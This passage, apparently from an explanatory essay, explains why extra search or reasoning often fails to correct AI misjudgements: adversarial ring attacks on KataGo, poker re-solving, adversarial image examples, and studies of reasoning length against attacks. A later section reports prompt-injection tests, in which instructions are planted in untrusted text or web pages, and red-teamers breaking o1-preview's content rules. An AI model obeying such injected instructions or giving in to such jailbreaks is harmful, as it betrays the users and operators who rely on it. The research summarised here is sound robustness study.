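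Averaging also makes early mistakes slow to correct. Suppose a move has an average value of 0.9 after 10,000 visits when the search finds a reply that makes the move worth 0. Even if every later visit scores 0, the average takes another 8,000 visits to fall to 0.5. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found that the time UCT needs grows exponentially with the depth of the decisions that matter.

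Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps were unlikely in Go, where gradually accumulated territory usually decides the game, whereas a chess game can end suddenly with the loss of a king. They offered this as one reason why Monte Carlo search worked better in Go. The adversary creates an exception by setting up the capture of a large ring, which decides the game in a few moves when one side appears to be far ahead.

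### Can more search make play worse?

Researchers in the 1980s, including Dana Nau and Judea Pearl, found artificial games in which deeper search led to worse decisions, an effect called *search pathology*. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) review this work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The cause is easiest to see with an evaluator that labels positions as won or lost and makes independent errors.

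Suppose an evaluator independently mislabels 10% of positions, and a player is in a lost position with 20 legal moves. Without search, the evaluator wrongly labels the position won 10% of the time. A search one move deep picks the best-looking move, so it rates the position as won if the evaluator mislabels even one of the 20 resulting positions, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

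Looking one move further ahead adds the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent also has 20 legal replies to each move. If only one of them wins, the search still misjudges the original position 24% of the time. If three replies win, the figure drops to about 0.3%, because the evaluator would have to mislabel all three. So search can help or harm depending on how often nearby positions in the tree have the same true value. Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that pathology is worst when players have many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can give only a few different scores. They found it in some chess endings and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it wasn't widespread in real games.

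Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo search can also be pathological. They built games in which every wrong move loses, and proved that more search leads to worse decisions even with a perfect evaluator, provided the search explores widely enough. For the proof to apply at a budget of 1,000 positions, the constant that controls exploration has to be at least about 8,500, which makes the search spread its visits almost evenly. Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in their chess experiments. In experiments with games from the same family as those in the proof, the effect appeared under a much wider range of conditions.

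Game-tree pathology, in which deeper search makes play worse, doesn't seem to explain KataGo's losses. More search generally makes KataGo harder to beat, including for the adversaries that exploit its misjudgement of rings. Pathology arises with artificial evaluators whose errors are independent from one position to the next, because choosing the best-looking move amplifies those errors. KataGo's errors about a ring are largely shared across positions, so search leaves them roughly unchanged until it looks past the capture.

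### How much search each attack survives

The table shows how often each adversary won when its victim used a given number of visits per move. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues. A dash means they give no exact figure. The "retrained" KataGo had been through nine rounds of training against successive adversaries.

| Attack | Victim | 512 visits | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1 million | 10 million |
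|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring attack | KataGo, 2022 | – | 97.3% | – | 82% | 72% |
| "Continuous" ring attack | KataGo, December 2023 | – | 65% | 27% | – | – |
| "Big" ring attack | KataGo, May 2024 | – | 75% | 56% | – | – |
| "a9" ring attack | Retrained KataGo | – | 59% | 42% | – | – |
| "Atari" ring attack | Retrained KataGo | 81% | 4% | – | – | – |
| "Stalling" ring attack | Retrained KataGo | 91% | 5% | – | – | – |
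| Ring attack on a transformer | Vision transformer | – | – | 78% | – | – |
| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | – | – | – | – |

Deeper search lowers the attack's win rate wherever the table allows a comparison, but often slowly. The original attack still won most of its games when KataGo used more than two thousand times as much search. The last two figures in that row come from 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

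The adversary's win rate can fall as the victim searches more, even if the victim still misjudges the same positions, because the adversary's search treats the victim as if it played without search, which becomes less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that in five of the nine games the adversary lost to KataGo at a million visits, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the adversary simulated some of the victim's search, it found the right move in all five, in two cases with only ten simulated visits. If it had gone on to win those games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. KataGo might also lose less often simply because it forms fewer rings when it searches more.

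The researchers therefore also tested KataGo directly on positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits, each taken from its last chance to win. The second group contains only positions in which the capture came three moves later.

| Visits | Correct move, 10 selected positions | Correct move, 6 three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
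| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

So search does correct some of these mistakes if the user is willing to wait. But the depth of a trap doesn't by itself explain how much search is needed. KataGo needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits to solve the last of the three-move traps. With 200 legal moves a turn, there are only 8 million sequences of three moves, so in this position the network's guidance saved little compared with trying everything. This is what we would expect from the PUCT formula if the network gave a key move a very low probability. The positions came from an older version of the adversary, and the ones that remained unsolved after a billion visits came from games against a victim that searched far more.

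Extra search also makes KataGo stronger in ordinary games, so Tseng and colleagues compared the two effects by playing each victim against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. The victim needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat that copy. The gift and atari attacks weakened much faster as search increased.

### Why the gift disappears and most rings do not

Wu attributes the difference to the gift exchange being short enough for search to follow to its end. In one game on the *Positional adversarial training* page, KataGo offered the two stones on move 344, and by move 347 the adversary's dead group had two eyes.

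KataGo's network ignores the superko rule in these positions, but its search applies the rule because it considers only legal moves. Two moves into the exchange, the search excludes the recapture. A move or two later, the adversary's group has two eyes, and the network recognises it as alive. The search therefore gets past the misjudged positions almost immediately and reaches ones that the network evaluates correctly.

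The pass attack fails against search because two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo's search then uses the actual score instead of the value head's estimate. A search that tries a pass and then the opponent's pass therefore finds the loss directly. Each further visit to that line adds the correct result to the average.

In a ring attack, the corresponding fact is the capture itself. Annotated games on the same page and on its companion, *Iterated adversarial training*, show how far ahead the capture can be. The counts below come from one game for each attack. For the gift attack, the last column counts the moves until the adversary's group was safe.

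| Attack | Victim's visits in this game | Moves from the fatal mistake to the capture |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 512 | 1 |
| Gift | 512 | 3 |
| Continuous | 65,536 | 7 |
| Big | 65,536 | 35 |
| a9 | 65,536 | at least 38 |

The atari attack also captures a ring, but in this game KataGo lost the ring by filling one of its own last liberties, which let the adversary capture the whole group on the next move. This fits the attack's drop from 81% to 4% as search increased. How far ahead the search must look to reach a correct judgement therefore seems to matter more than whether the attack involves a ring.

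One game per attack is weak evidence, and any attack that beats a heavily searching victim must have set a trap that the victim's search missed. The counts also include moves that the players could have left out. The stalling attack fits the pattern less well. In its annotated game, the adversary captured the ring more than 100 moves after KataGo's last chance, though it could have captured it much sooner, but the attack wins only 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Its ring fights may be easier for search to solve. The atari and stalling adversaries also stopped improving in training before they learned to beat heavier search. The a9 adversary, which trained for longer, beat the same victim 42% of the time at 65,536 visits, so the other two adversaries' failure doesn't show that search had made this victim safe.

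Pelrine's attempts follow a similar pattern. He carried out the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. With ring attacks, he beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third try, and he had earlier beaten it and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

### Poker programs that recovered lost distinctions

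In poker, search has made up for a coarse description much more successfully. Programs for limit hold'em sorted hands into buckets, and Johanson and colleagues measured how much an opponent could win by exploiting differences between hands that the buckets ignored. In no-limit hold'em, players can also bet any amount up to all their chips, so programs planned for a few bet sizes and treated any other bet as one of those.

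The bluffing game with 2 chips in the pot shows what this costs. Against a bet of 2 chips, the second player should call half the time, so that bluffing gains nothing on average. Against a bet of 1 chip, it should call two thirds of the time, because a bluff then risks less to win the same pot. Suppose a program treats both bets as bets of 2 and always calls half the time. A bluff of 1 chip now earns

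$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 0.5 \text{ chips}$$

on average, and the opponent can take this profit with every hopeless hand. The program's randomising doesn't help, because it mixes in the right proportions for the wrong bet.

In 2009, Waugh and colleagues showed in small poker games that finer groups alone did not reliably solve the problem. In 2017, Lisý and Bowling tested leading no-limit programs that relied on such groups against a simple attacker with a short search. The attacker could win more per hand from these programs than they would have lost by folding every time.

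Two programs from around that time, DeepStack and Libratus, *re-solved* the situation in front of them during play. When an opponent made an unexpected bet, the program built a new, smaller game that began with the actual bet and computed an approximate equilibrium for the rest of the hand. As in any search with hidden cards, the calculation covers every hand that either player might hold. In the example, the new game contains a bet of 1 chip, so the program calls two thirds of the time and the bluff earns nothing. Libratus beat top professionals, and Lisý and Bowling's attacker lost money against DeepStack.

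Re-solving works here because the player can easily recover the missing distinctions without relying on the coarse description that caused the problem. The opponent announces the bet, the player can see its own cards, and a hand ends after at most four rounds of betting with a comparison that the rules define exactly. Early in a hand, however, DeepStack still used a neural network to estimate values beyond the reach of its search, and an error shared across those estimates could remain after re-solving, as it does in Go.

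Search therefore corrects a misjudgement when it has enough computation to reach facts that don't depend on the faulty evaluator. These facts include bet sizes, legal moves, final scores and the capture of a ring, though a Go program has to search through many misjudged positions to reach the capture. Programmers can sometimes supply such a fact directly. In KataGo, hand-written code marks the stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, and the network receives these marks as an input. This works because a ladder is a nearly forced sequence that a simple routine can follow to its end. A fight around a large ring has far too many branches for the same approach.

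## What do image classifiers misread, and does extra computation help?

An image classifier's errors are the purest case of misperception because its task involves no strategy. It has no opponent's move to anticipate and no mixture of actions to get right. Leaving aside ambiguous pictures, each picture has one correct label, and a classifier that always gave it could be completely predictable without any disadvantage. The classifier also has no further moves to play that would reveal whether its label was right, whereas a Go program can in principle correct a bad evaluation by playing on until the rules decide the game.

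An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned system misjudges it. With images, the attacker starts from a picture $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly and looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to one of the numbers in the picture, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A common limit, 8/255, lets each number move by up to eight steps. The definition also requires the correct label to stay the same, which human viewers normally judge.

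A fooled classifier responds differently to two pictures that should get the same label. KataGo's network makes the opposite mistake with the superko rule, treating different situations alike.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by $\varepsilon$, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Each change then raises the score, and the total rise is $\varepsilon m n$ for a picture with $n$ numbers and weights of average size $m$.

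Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, and scale them to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the average weight has a size of 0.01. Changing each number by 1/255, a single step of brightness, moves the score by

$$\frac{0.01 \times 150{,}528}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The usual logistic formula converts a score of −3 into a 5% probability that the picture shows a cat. The attack raises the score to 2.9, or a 95% probability.

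Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than deliberate ones. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail against a much fainter deliberate change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Their *fast gradient sign method* changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in a single step, raising or lowering each one according to which direction would increase the network's error. They tested it on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks trained on digits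 with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of the altered digits.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation held strictly, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. This rules out strict linearity, though a network's output could still climb steadily along a path that crosses many boundaries. Even then, the arithmetic doesn't explain why training makes a network so sensitive to these particular changes.

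### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average. It is *robust* if it still does so after the worst alteration the attacker is allowed to make:

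$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose the shape of the ears gives the right label for 90% of pictures, and no small alteration to a picture can change that shape. Suppose also that a faint texture gives the right label for 99%, but an attacker can reverse the texture at will. Training that rewards only accuracy favours the texture, so the resulting classifier is right 99% of the time on ordinary pictures and never right under attack. A classifier that used the ears would be right 90% of the time in both cases.

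To find out whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with the wrong labels:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and picked a target class at random, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat".
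4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new classifier on the result.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It should have scored about 10% if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the old classifier. A classifier trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%. In a stricter version, the researchers gave every dog the same wrong label, and did likewise for each of the other classes. Relying on what a person sees in the pictures would then have consistently led the new classifier to wrong answers in the test, but it still scored 43.7%.

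At least some adversarial alterations therefore carry real information about the target class. The classifier's mistake resembles that of a player who values every position of a given type by that type's average result. The texture accurately predicts the class in ordinary pictures, and the attacker exploits this by placing the texture where it doesn't belong.

In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an attack-resistant classifier. A classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was also fairly resistant, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the network or the training method.

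Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that contain nothing a new classifier can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that a little visible information about the target class leaks into the randomly labelled pictures, which could account for a small part of the 63.3%. The stricter version is less open to this objection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden patterns are, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone if they are as useful as ordinary features.

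### Features that overlap inside the network

More recent work looks at how networks store features. Each layer describes a picture as a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature such as "has whiskers" as a direction in the space of these lists. A network can represent more features than the list has dimensions, but the directions then can't all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature $j$ as

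$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features.

Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of the directions for 200 unrelated features. If five of these features are fully active in an ordinary picture, they add 0.25 to the reading for "cat", an amount the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who raises all 200 by just 0.1 adds 1, as much as a real cat would. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

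Stevinson and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task in which a formula gives the correct class of any input, so nobody has to judge whether an alteration has changed it. The network had to pass information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The researchers used the overlaps to calculate the most damaging change to an input, then compared it with the change that a standard attack found by taking many small steps. The two changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the layer had one dimension per class, the overlaps disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

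The evidence from real photographs is weaker. In CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two dimensions before the output, the overlaps predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Overlap in earlier layers may also contribute but is harder to measure, because nobody knows in advance which features those layers contain.

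Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the main cause of this vulnerability. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, and training on attacks reduced both. They then studied ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, with a tool that tries to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The tool reconstructed the activity more accurately in attack-resistant versions of the network, which suggests less overlap between features. But they had no way to change the overlap in a real network directly, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more resistant.

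Stevinson and colleagues differ from Ilyas and colleagues on what makes a feature fragile. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to everything relevant to the decision, and fragile in a network that doesn't.

### Why one altered picture fools many classifiers

An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools separately trained classifiers, even if their networks have different designs. An attacker can therefore create one with their own classifier and use it against a system whose workings they can't see.

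If the alterations exploit real patterns in the data, they should also fool other classifiers, because classifiers that learn from similar pictures will pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the consistently mislabelled pictures, which they had made using a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were the ones ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples, from which nothing can be learned, don't transfer to other networks.

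Stevinson and colleagues explain transfer by how features are arranged. They trained pairs of small networks from different random starting points and varied how features occurred together in the data.

| Features in the training data | Arrangement in the two networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Occur independently | Largely arbitrary | 5% |
| Occur in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
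| Occur in a fixed circular pattern | Nearly the same | 98% |

Real photographs have many such regularities. The photograph classifiers also developed similar overlaps from different starting points. These overlaps reflected how alike the classes look, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to classes it resembles less.

If an attack developed against one classifier fails against a second, that is weak evidence that the second is safe. The Go-playing transformer also held up well against the ring adversary until the adversary was trained against it.

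### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also records a classifier's score under other attacks when that score is lower. The table gives the leading results and two older ones for comparison. The last row is a classifier with about a billion parameters from Wang and others (2024), as cited in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

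| Pictures | Allowed change | Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | An early defence, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Large classifier, 2024 | 83.9% | 71% |

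*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a 2024 classifier first on CIFAR-10. The classifier's developers trained it on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual training set, but it misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack.

These scores are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. A rival classifier scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but attacks adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.1%.

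The leading CIFAR-10 classifier is only about one point less accurate on ordinary pictures than the ordinarily trained one in the table, but the gap is usually larger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design. Under the limits in the table, the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best ordinary classifiers now reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. Only two robust classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

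All of these robust classifiers were trained on attacked pictures. The example with ears and texture shows why this can lower accuracy, since a classifier that gives up the texture scores 90% instead of 99%. Ilyas and colleagues also describe cases in which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Models that take both pictures and text have the same weakness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three related models on questions about attacked pictures. LLaVA-v1.5, which had no training on attacks, scored 0%. A version whose image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) had some training on attacks scored 23%. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, which was trained on attacks from the start, scored 61%.

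### More computation against attacks in text

The simplest way to use more computation on a picture is to add random noise to many copies, classify each one and take the most common label. This doesn't help the linear classifier in the example, because the noise averages out and every copy still contains the attacker's shift of 5.9. Real networks aren't linear, and a method of this kind, called randomized smoothing, does make them more robust. But Zaremba and colleagues point out that its designers have to choose the noise with the expected attacks in mind.

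Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more general approach, letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train them against the attacks they studied. They varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attacker's text or the number of attempts, and recorded how often attacks succeeded.

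In one group of tests, the model was told to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore an accompanying passage of untrusted text, which an attacker had written to provoke a particular wrong answer. In another test, the model answered questions using a web page into which an attacker had inserted instructions. With the attacker's resources held fixed, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some of the arithmetic tests it rose first, probably because a model that reasons very little can't follow the attacker's instructions either.

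Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

Longer reasoning didn't help everywhere:

- **Unclear rules.** An automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Many of the rephrased requests no longer clearly broke a rule, so the researchers attribute this to ambiguity in the rules and the grading.
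- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** Some inputs made the model reason less, which left it more vulnerable. This worked much better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The model sometimes got stuck in loops that used up computation without helping.

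Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the main finding with 12 openly available models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored inserted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. As in the OpenAI study, more reasoning did not clearly improve robustness to plainly harmful requests.

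The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. As another model's reasoning grew longer, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained none of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token has an independent probability $p$ of containing something harmful, the probability that harmful content appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is $1 - (1-p)^L$. With $p = 0.0001$, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The practical danger depends on the attacker's aim. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the answer leaves it out, but repeating an inserted instruction may do no harm if the model then rejects it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk entirely, because some models use outside tools while they reason.

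### More computation on a misread picture

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that takes images. They used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard and that also fool many other models. McDonald and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. The model also became more accurate on the unaltered pictures, so some of the drop may come from better overall classification rather than resistance to the attack.

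The text tests were easier because the model could reread the instructions to check what to ignore, much as a poker program can check the actual bet. A model that misreads a picture can reason only from its own faulty description.

McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird. Three models described the picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that didn't see it, then chose a label from the description, using either a little or a lot of reasoning.

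| Model that described the picture | Description, in brief | Label with little reasoning | Label with much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on attacks | An abstract image of a person swimming | Seashore | Seashore |
| Some training on attacks | A black duck swimming | Drake | Drake |
| Extensive training on attacks | A black bird, possibly a duck, swimming | Redshank | American coot |

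Extra reasoning led to the right label only when the description had kept enough detail from the image. If a coot was described as a swimming person, more reasoning about that description would not identify the coot.

The researchers then had the same three models classify all 200 pictures themselves by choosing from 30 labels, with and without written reasoning.

| Training on attacks | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
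|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Some | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning brought a statistically significant gain only for the two models that had trained on attacks. But the difference between the models is small. Out of 200 pictures, those two classified 19 and 22 more correctly with reasoning, and the model without such training classified 13 more correctly. Two much larger models without such training classified 1 and 10 more correctly, although they had to choose from 1,000 labels.

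In a stronger test, the attacker had full access to each model and could alter the picture step by step, changing each pixel value by up to a quarter of its full range. The model had to name one property of an object, such as its shape. The prompt also included a sentence giving the right answer, with an instruction to trust it over the picture. The researchers added computation by repeating that sentence. Five copies raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most heavily trained one. The added text slowed the attacker far more when the model could already read attacked pictures fairly well.

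The same pattern appeared in InternVL 3.5, a model built for long reasoning. Reasoning for thousands of tokens helped significantly only after the researchers had trained the model's image encoder on attacks. In one altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

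Computation and perception aren't entirely separate, since a reasoning model may detect details that its first description missed. Some versions with a more strongly trained encoder also gained little from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest this is because training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could have.

### When people see the change too

The correct label of a picture depends on human judgement, not on rules as in Go. So if an alteration also changes what people see, the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.

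In one test, the attacker tried to make each of the three models call a round football a cube. A noise-like pattern fooled the untrained model, even though the ball still looked round. The attack fooled the most heavily trained model only by making the ball look like a cuboid, and the cuboid had to be more convincing when the prompt stated emphatically that the ball was round. McDonald and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that attacks on robust models tend to produce changes people can interpret.

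A robust model seems to rely on more of the features people use, so fooling it means changing those features. This suggests that a strong enough alteration aimed at such a model could also mislead people, but the football pictures don't measure how often. A proper comparison would give people and models the same altered pictures, limit both to the same size of change and record whether people's answers shift towards the attacker's target. Viewing time would matter too, since someone who gets only a glimpse can't check a first impression against the details.

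## Why does adapting during a match rarely cure a misperception?

Adapting during a match can cure a misperception only if the player gets evidence that its judgement was wrong, gets it while it can still help, and traces it to the right cause. KataGo's network stays fixed during play, so it doesn't learn from a match. Even a version that did would have little evidence to learn from during a ring attack.

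### A warning that comes too late

KataGo usually gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning until about one move before it loses its ring. Wang and colleagues measured the error of its predictions with *cross-entropy*, which equals $-\ln p$ when a program gave probability $p$ to the actual result. A correct prediction made with 99% confidence scores 0.01, a 50–50 prediction scores 0.69, and a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence scores 4.6. KataGo's error in these games would therefore have been much lower if it had predicted 50–50.

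When KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, this error stayed high on average until late in the games that the adversary won. It came close to the level of KataGo's self-play games only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

Calculating these errors requires knowing who won. During a game, a program can only compare each estimate with the next one, as *temporal-difference learning* does when it moves each estimate towards the one that follows. If KataGo's estimates run 99.2%, 99.3%, 99.1%, the method barely changes them.

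The estimate usually collapses too late to help. At 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, so a warning one move before the capture is about five moves late. The simplest form of temporal-difference learning would then correct only the position just before the collapse. Carrying the correction back to the last chance would take about five more games through the same positions, and an attacker has no reason to repeat those positions.

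The warning can also be erratic. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, while the two sides kept recapturing at the same spot. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. A second evaluator with different weaknesses could therefore have given an earlier warning, but KataGo relies on only one.

The result of a game shows that something went wrong but not what. In the game that the research team's Go expert annotated, KataGo made about 150 moves and received one result. Reviewing the game with the same evaluator wouldn't help much, because the evaluator would still rate the ring as safe at the point where KataGo should have saved it.

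### Perfect feedback, missing distinction

Even clear feedback after every round isn't enough to correct a misperception if the player's description of the situation leaves out the distinction that matters. Suppose a no-regret learner repeatedly plays the two-situation game, in which "left" is correct in A and "right" in B. It receives its score each time but can't tell A from B.

The learner is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as the best fixed rule available to it. If it cannot tell situations A and B apart, it has only two such rules, "always left" and "always right". If the opponent picks A and B equally often, each rule averages 1/2. A learner that can tell the situations apart has four rules, one of which is correct every time.

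The table applies the regret bound for multiplicative weights, $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$, to $N$ fixed rules over $T$ rounds.

| Learner | Fixed rules | Best rule's average in the worst case | Guarantee after 1,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell A from B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.499 |
| Can tell A from B | 4 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.999 |

More practice brings the first learner closer to 1/2 but never beyond it. Its regret per round also approaches zero, so by that measure it has almost nothing left to improve. Each answer is right about half the time, so the errors look like bad luck.

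If the opponent picks A 70% of the time, the learner will move towards "left" and average about 0.7. It is exploiting the opponent's predictability, but it still perceives the situation no better than before.

Giving the learner every distinction that could matter helps only if it has enough experience, and a single match provides little. Ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 possible descriptions and $2^{1024}$ fixed rules. With that many rules, the same formula guarantees an average of only about 0.40 after 1,000 rounds, which is worse than the guarantee for the learner that can't tell A from B. After a million rounds, the guarantee rises to 0.98.

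### The least wrong model available

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, the economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014) study what happens when a player keeps learning from data but never considers the true explanation. Each player has a set of models of how its actions lead to results, and it is *misspecified* if none of these models is true. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the player acts optimally given its beliefs, and it believes only the models that best fit the data its own actions produce.

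For one player without private information, the misfit of model $\theta$ is

$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is how often the player takes action $x$, $Q(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of result $y$ after that action, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for that result. The average is over results that actually occur. This measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, follows from ordinary Bayesian updating. If one model's misfit exceeds another's by $d$, the odds in favour of the worse one shrink roughly as $e^{-dt}$ over $t$ observations. More data therefore makes the player more certain of the best-fitting model it has, even if that model is wrong.

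In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, which gives revenues of 68 and 20. The seller assumes that average sales are $a - bx$ at price $x$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, are outside these ranges, so the seller never considers them.

| Seller's behaviour | Best-fitting model | Expected revenue at price 2 | Expected revenue at price 10 |
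|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 2 | $a = 40$, $b = 3$ | 68 | 100 |
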